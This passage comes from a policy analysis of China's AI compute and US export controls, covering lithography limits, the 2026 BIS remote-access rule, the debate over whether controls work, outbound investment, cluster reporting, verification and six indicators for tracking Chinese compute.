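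*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, estimates that China has several hundred deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the generation before the most advanced. It projects that they will be able to print millions of high-end dies in 2026, and calls for limits on both new purchases and upgrades. Such limits would probably not reduce Huawei's output immediately, because Huawei is shorter of high-bandwidth memory than of dies. But memory production is growing, and a lithography machine that arrives in 2026 will still be running if dies later become the main constraint.

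The United States can't enforce equipment controls alone, since many of the machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. Tokyo Electron's US president said new regulations reduced the company's sales to China in 2025, PYMNTS reported. The same article described a call to restrict the components China would need to build its own machines. A draft amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require the government to list the most important equipment within 90 days of the law passing and update the list every year.

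### The remote-access rule

BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent their computing power to a Chinese developer, even if nobody could ship the same chips to Beijing. But BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May that advanced chips for companies with a Chinese parent already needed a licence.

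A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals. BIS said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

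"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or less than 1% of the estimated computing power at Huawei's Horinger campus.

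Data centres count together if their operators link them to work as a single system. If a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, each site is below the threshold, and the developer can serve users from all ten. But training one large model across the sites would require linking them, which would probably put all 7,000 chips under the rule.

The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies with American parents.

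One large remaining gap is that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, according to the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). The article also describes suppliers reacting quickly to the new policy. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

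CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, had advised BIS against a rule like this in its comments on the October 2023 chip controls. It thought few Chinese companies would need to rent American chips while the performance gap between American and Chinese chips was fairly small. It also warned that a ban would encourage substitutes and make Chinese AI harder to observe. The first point is now out of date, since chips abroad made up more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese compute. The warning about observation still applies, because a foreign company that rents out chips knows roughly how much computing its Chinese customers use, and it would no longer know if they moved that computing to China.

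### Is money or chips the tighter limit?

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

A recent funding round valued Moonshot at about 235 billion yuan ($35 billion), so it is unlikely to be short of money. If money were all it needed, it could outbid other customers for accelerators in China and keep to its schedule. It expects a delay, which suggests that the supply of suitable chips is a tighter limit than money, at least for a leading developer.

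The evidence has weaknesses. The doubling is a forecast for a complete loss of access, which hasn't happened, and a company that dislikes a rule has a reason to emphasise the harm. These developers also face constraints other than chips. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, has missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One source attributed this partly to American companies' defences against distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Zhipu had still hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay it until 2027.

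Zhipu has also found ways to use less computing power. In November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, by the company's account, performs as well as models three or four times its size. A chip shortage can therefore slow a developer less than one would expect from the computing power it lacks.

Before the rule, money could buy a lot of extra computing abroad. In the formula for usable compute, the rule reduces the number of accelerators obtainable but leaves the budget unchanged. DeepSeek's October funding round will probably buy less frontier training than it would have under the old rules. The rental market fits this explanation. The hourly price of an Nvidia B300 fell 7% after the end of October, to about 48 yuan ($7.19), and The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

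### The dispute over chip controls

Supporters of the chip controls argue that more spending won't help China buy technology that isn't for sale to it. *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, names Anthropic and "many tech hawks" among these supporters. They believe that AI may soon speed up its own development, which would make an American lead in compute especially valuable over the next few years. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, adds that China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls, so relaxing them wouldn't end it.

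Nvidia's Jensen Huang leads the other side. He and his allies argue that tighter controls would speed up China's progress towards self-reliance, and that selling chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) also opposes the current approach. Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, Nvidia wants to sell to them, and corporations help fund the foundation that Castro runs.

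CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* makes the most specific case against controls. It accepts that China already wanted to replace American technology, but argues that the controls drew in Chinese companies and researchers who had been less committed to that goal. State-backed chip designers then gained customers that would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

The dates support FDD's view of the state's own spending. The Big Fund's first phase dates from 2014, four years before American policy began to tighten. Its second and third phases were larger, but Wang links them to the shocks of the Go-playing program AlphaGo and of ChatGPT. She also notes that Beijing set up the national AI fund days after Washington tightened chip controls in January 2025. Nearly all of that fund's money came from the Big Fund's third phase, which the state had set up eight months earlier, so the timing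 is weak evidence of retaliation.

The dates fit CSIS's argument better for private companies. DeepSeek preferred Nvidia chips for years and announced its move to Huawei only in April 2026. American controls help protect Huawei's market, but Beijing could protect Chinese chipmakers without them. When Washington permitted sales of the H200, Beijing kept the chips out.

Market share is an unreliable measure of China's AI chip output because domestic suppliers' share can rise without any growth in production. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that Chinese suppliers will have 50% of the country's AI chip market in 2026. If a country buys 80 foreign chips and 20 of its own, domestic suppliers have 20% of the market. If foreign sales then fall to 20 chips and domestic sales stay the same, the domestic share rises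 to 50%, but the country gets 60 fewer new chips.

*The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) cites a European Commission study that found China's share of the global semiconductor industry rose by 18% between 2017 and 2023, despite the bans. That figure covers chips of every kind, so it is weak evidence about AI accelerators.

China's capacity to make older types of chip grew four times as fast as world demand from 2014 to 2025, and CSIS now puts it at about half of the world's total. Chinese companies could buy most of the machines for those chips. Accelerators need machines that China can't freely buy, and those Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Advanced chips are harder to make in any case, so export controls can't explain the whole difference. But it is what one would expect if state money works well when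 equipment is for sale and much more slowly when it isn't.

Rhodium Group estimates the ratio of the compute the United States would have in 2030 to the compute Chinese companies could use, including chips they rent abroad.

| American policy | If Chinese chip output grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese companies renting through American cloud providers | 5 times | 3 times |
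| Strict enforcement, and no H200 exports | 17 times | 5 times |

If the critics are right that strict controls would make Chinese output grow quickly and looser ones would leave it growing slowly, the American lead in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy. Strict controls would give a larger lead in 2027, at 12 times versus 7 times under looser ones. The critics' case therefore depends mostly on what happens after 2030, when China would have a stronger chip industry under strict controls.

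Export controls can restrict China's advanced computing and speed up its move to domestic chips at the same time. After the November rule, shares in Chinese makers of chip equipment and memory jumped, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*. Chinese analysts quoted by Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, expect the curbs to do both. Supporters of controls have the better evidence about the next two or three years. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, makes a good case that delay alone won't secure a lasting American lead, and that the United States also needs to keep investing in its own industry.

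### Limits on outbound investment

Little American investment in Chinese AI was left to stop when the US limits on it took effect in January 2025. According to Wang, funds that raise money in dollars fell from nearly 14% of Chinese venture fundraising in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025. State investors and large Chinese companies have since supplied sums that would have been enormous for any foreign venture fund.

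Wang argues that such rules don't address the limiting factor because they act on the supply of funding, but she doesn't think they are useless. The American rule is also meant to cut off the help that comes with the money, such as management advice and introductions to customers and skilled staff. State investors may be a poor substitute for that help, particularly if they want a local office and a quick exit. Losing it probably matters more to a young software company than to DeepSeek.

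She proposes instead that governments limit Chinese AI companies' access to foreign markets. That could stop a repeat of the electric car industry's export boom, but it seems less likely to slow frontier training. Foreign sales are another source of money, and if money isn't the binding constraint, losing some of it shouldn't change much.

### Reporting of large clusters

In October 2023 President Biden ordered owners of very large AI clusters to report them to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order's initial threshold was 100 exaflops in a single data centre, or about 100,000 H100s. A Chinese law with the same threshold would not have covered even Horinger, which has an estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents.

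If a regulator demanded full reports at a much lower threshold, it could spend most of its time on centres that no frontier developer wants to use. The 760 H100s in the remote-access rule are equivalent to about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and many of China's half-idle public centres are around that size.

The spending boom has also spread these centres widely. The Strategist notes that Shaanxi built 22 large data centres though it was not one of the plan's hubs, so a list of official hubs would leave them out. Few of China's AI data centres are large clusters, so it would make sense to inspect only those and ask the small sites for a few basic facts, such as the number and type of chips, the owner and the network connection.

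The small sites still matter as reserve computing capacity. The official count for 2025 included about 2.4 billion idle accelerator-hours, equivalent to more than 270,000 accelerators sitting unused all year. Better networking could allow some of them to be used together on the same model.

Pooled training could also be hard to detect from outside. In the earlier example, ten clusters each send out 200 gigabytes whenever they exchange results. If they do this after every training step, or about every 10 seconds, they need very fast lines, which an inspector could look for. If they do it only every 500 steps over the slower line, each cluster sends an average of about 0.24 gigabits a second, which could easily pass for ordinary traffic. A reporting law based only on the size of each site would become less reliable as these methods improve. Counting linked sites together, as the American rule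 does, is a better starting point.

### International verification

If China and the United States agreed to limit the computing used to train AI models, each would need to check that the other was complying.

State ownership could make China's compliance easier to verify. The three telecom operators and local government platforms together hold roughly half of the AI computing market, and Beijing can order them to open their records. A national database already shows how most of the country's computing is being used. But the Chinese government would be supplying the evidence of its own compliance, so American inspectors would want independent checks, such as satellite images, electricity records and site visits.

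Limits on a country's total compute would be especially hard to verify, because nobody knows how much it already has. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high figures for smuggled chips is about 16 times the estimated computing power of Horinger, so a country could hide an entire campus within that uncertainty. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts, about five times the power that Horinger's four buildings can support.

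A limit on the size of individual clusters would be easier to check, because a large site's cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. Most of China's public centres are too small to break such a limit on their own, so inspectors could begin with a few dozen sites and watch for links between the rest.

### What to watch instead of headline budgets

Six indicators are more useful than announced totals, though each has its own blind spot.

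| Indicator | A recent figure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paid-in capital | 30.1 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) of the 100 billion planned for the internet regulator's fund | Whether the money went to AI |
| Equipment deliveries | Several hundred deep ultraviolet machines in China | Unused machines, and tools made in China |
| Memory output | Enough Chinese high-bandwidth memory for about 240,000 Huawei accelerators in 2026 | Stockpiled and smuggled memory |
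| Cluster size | 42 large AI clusters at the end of 2025 | Smaller sites that work together |
| Power connections | Over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity | Empty halls, and servers that don't run AI |
| Utilisation | About 37% of accelerator-hours in 2025 | Probably the large internet companies' own clusters |

Equipment deliveries give the earliest warning, because a machine has to arrive and start working before it can add to the chip supply. They can mislead when companies stockpile ahead of new controls or leave a machine unused, as HSMC did in Wuhan.

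Electricity supply is less of a constraint in China than in some other countries. Data centres use only 1.68% of the country's electricity, according to The Strategist. A new grid connection mainly shows where a large cluster could go, while the electricity a site draws shows whether the site is in use.

The indicators are most informative together. If equipment deliveries rise but memory output doesn't, the new machines may be making phone chips. If power capacity grows while utilisation falls, local governments are probably building more centres without customers. Rising memory output, larger clusters and high utilisation would together be good evidence that state money had begun to add to frontier compute.

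### The risk of error in both directions

Wang observes that foreign commentators on Chinese AI tend to say either that Beijing can direct unlimited resources at a technology and force it to advance, or that officials waste huge sums on whatever is politically fashionable.

The first story can lead governments to race against Chinese capabilities that don't exist. One article encouraged this mistake by comparing a US general's estimate of all Chinese AI spending with the Pentagon's budget for AI research alone. Inflated budget figures also make it harder to argue for caution at home. Rhodium Group explains that people who want to slow frontier development for safety reasons believe the United States can risk doing so only if China slows down too. A politician who takes the 2 trillion yuan plan as proof that China is catching up will be less willing to support a slowdown.

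Restrictions based on a false alarm also do harm. Data-centre operators in South-East Asia are losing customers, and Nanos and colleagues report that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. That harm may be justified if the restrictions limit a real threat, but not if the threat exists mostly in press releases.

The second story can make governments overlook slow gains in chipmaking. Someone who knew only about idle data centres and failed chip projects would not expect XMC to have helped launch YMTC, or Chinese memory factories to narrow Nvidia's lead over Huawei.

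Overestimating a data-centre budget is easier to correct than underestimating a chip factory. Within two or three years, satellite images and chip sales will show whether the data centres opened and what went into them. The mistake about the factory may take longer to notice, and by then its owner will have the lithography machines. A government can therefore wait for evidence before reacting to a new data-centre budget, but it has less time to decide whether to restrict a shipment of those machines.
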